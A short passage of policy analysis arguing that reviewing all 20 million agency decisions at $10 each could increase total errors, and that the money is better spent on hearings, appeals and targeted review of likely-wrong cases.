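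Reviewing all 20 million decisions at $10 each would cost $200 million. If 0.5 percent of the decisions were wrong and reviewers caught 40 percent of those errors, review would still increase the total number of errors if reviewers wrongly changed more than about one in 500 correct decisions. An agency in that position would do better to spend the money on hearings, appeals and review of the cases most likely to be wrong.
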